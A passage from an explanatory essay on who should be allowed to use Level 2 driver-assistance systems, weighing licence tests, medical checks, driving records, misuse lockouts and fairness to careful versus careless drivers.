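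Bazilinskyy and colleagues also propose a tiered licence. Drivers would have to prove that they can supervise a car before they may use one that lets them look away, just as pilots have to master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. This is sensible as far as skills go, but the assessors' behaviour only shows what experts consider good practice, and nobody has tested whether candidates who meet the criteria have fewer crashes. One assessor attributed his own alertness to his profession, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less.

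A practical test also has the same weakness as the 20-driver test, because almost anyone will watch the road with an examiner in the car. The Dutch test lasts about 30 minutes, which the researchers consider too short to show whether someone can stay attentive through a long, monotonous drive. They would leave that to training. A licence test could therefore keep out people who can't take over properly, but it would do little about capable drivers who don't bother to watch the road.

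### Restricting access by fitness or by record

Many countries require medical checks or more frequent licence renewals for older drivers. These checks could also cover driver assistance, but the reasoning depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver must be able to drive whenever the system fails, so someone who is unfit to drive manually is also unfit to supervise. Assistance is therefore a poor reason to relax the medical standard for a licence. There may be a reason to add to the standard, because a person can drive competently and still supervise badly.

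If an authority let an 85-year-old keep her licence but barred her from using driver assistance, she would have to do all the driving herself, which might be more dangerous. The cognitive tests tried so far are too inaccurate to determine whether a particular driver would be safer with or without assistance.

A driving record has the advantage of reflecting what someone has done. Tesla used a safety score to choose early users of its Full Self-Driving beta. A strict rule based on driving records might have kept Joshua Brown, who had eight speeding offences, from using Autopilot. But it would also exclude many people who speed and never crash with the assistance on, and it couldn't identify drivers before their first offence.

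Records of how a driver supervises the system would be more relevant. A car could keep a lockout in force after a restart, or require retraining after several lockouts. This would have singled out the one driver in the Tesla trial, but it might have penalized that driver only for holding the wheel lightly. Longer penalties need better sensors and a way for drivers to appeal.

### The case for and against designing for the extreme user

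The strength of the practical case depends on how large a share of crashes a few drivers cause. Suppose that ten drivers in every 1,000 cause half of all crashes due to inattention. A safeguard that cuts those ten drivers' crashes by 80% prevents 40% of all these crashes, while one that cuts everyone else's by 20% prevents only 10%. If the ten cause just 5% of the crashes, the first safeguard prevents 4% and the second 19%. These numbers are invented, and recordings from real cars have not yet shown which example is closer to reality.

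The argument from harm to other people depends less on the totals. A buyer can accept a risk in exchange for comfort, but a cyclist on the same road gets none of the comfort and has no say. A careless user can still hit the cyclist, however careful the average user is. Carmakers can foresee that some owners will text, and blaming those drivers afterwards doesn't protect the cyclist, even if drivers are responsible for their own carelessness and designers needn't anticipate every abuse.

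Drivers also should not be blamed for limited ability. A driver who watches the road conscientiously but responds late has done nothing wrong and has a reasonable claim to help, such as a longer following distance or some training. A driver who repeatedly ignores warnings, however, may have forfeited the right to use driver assistance.

Age limits treat these two drivers alike, and they treat capable older people as if they were typical of their age group. Even in the Newcastle experiment, older and younger drivers' takeover times overlapped considerably. A person like Joan Spalding could lose her home because of a wrong decision. Restrictions based on personality would be even harder to defend, because they would penalise people for a disposition before they had done anything, and applicants could give whatever answers would get them access to the system.

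The drawbacks of strict attention limits are smaller but affect far more people, because careful drivers get needless alerts too. That seems fair when an alert takes a second to answer and a missed hazard could kill someone else, but it becomes less fair as false alarms become more common.
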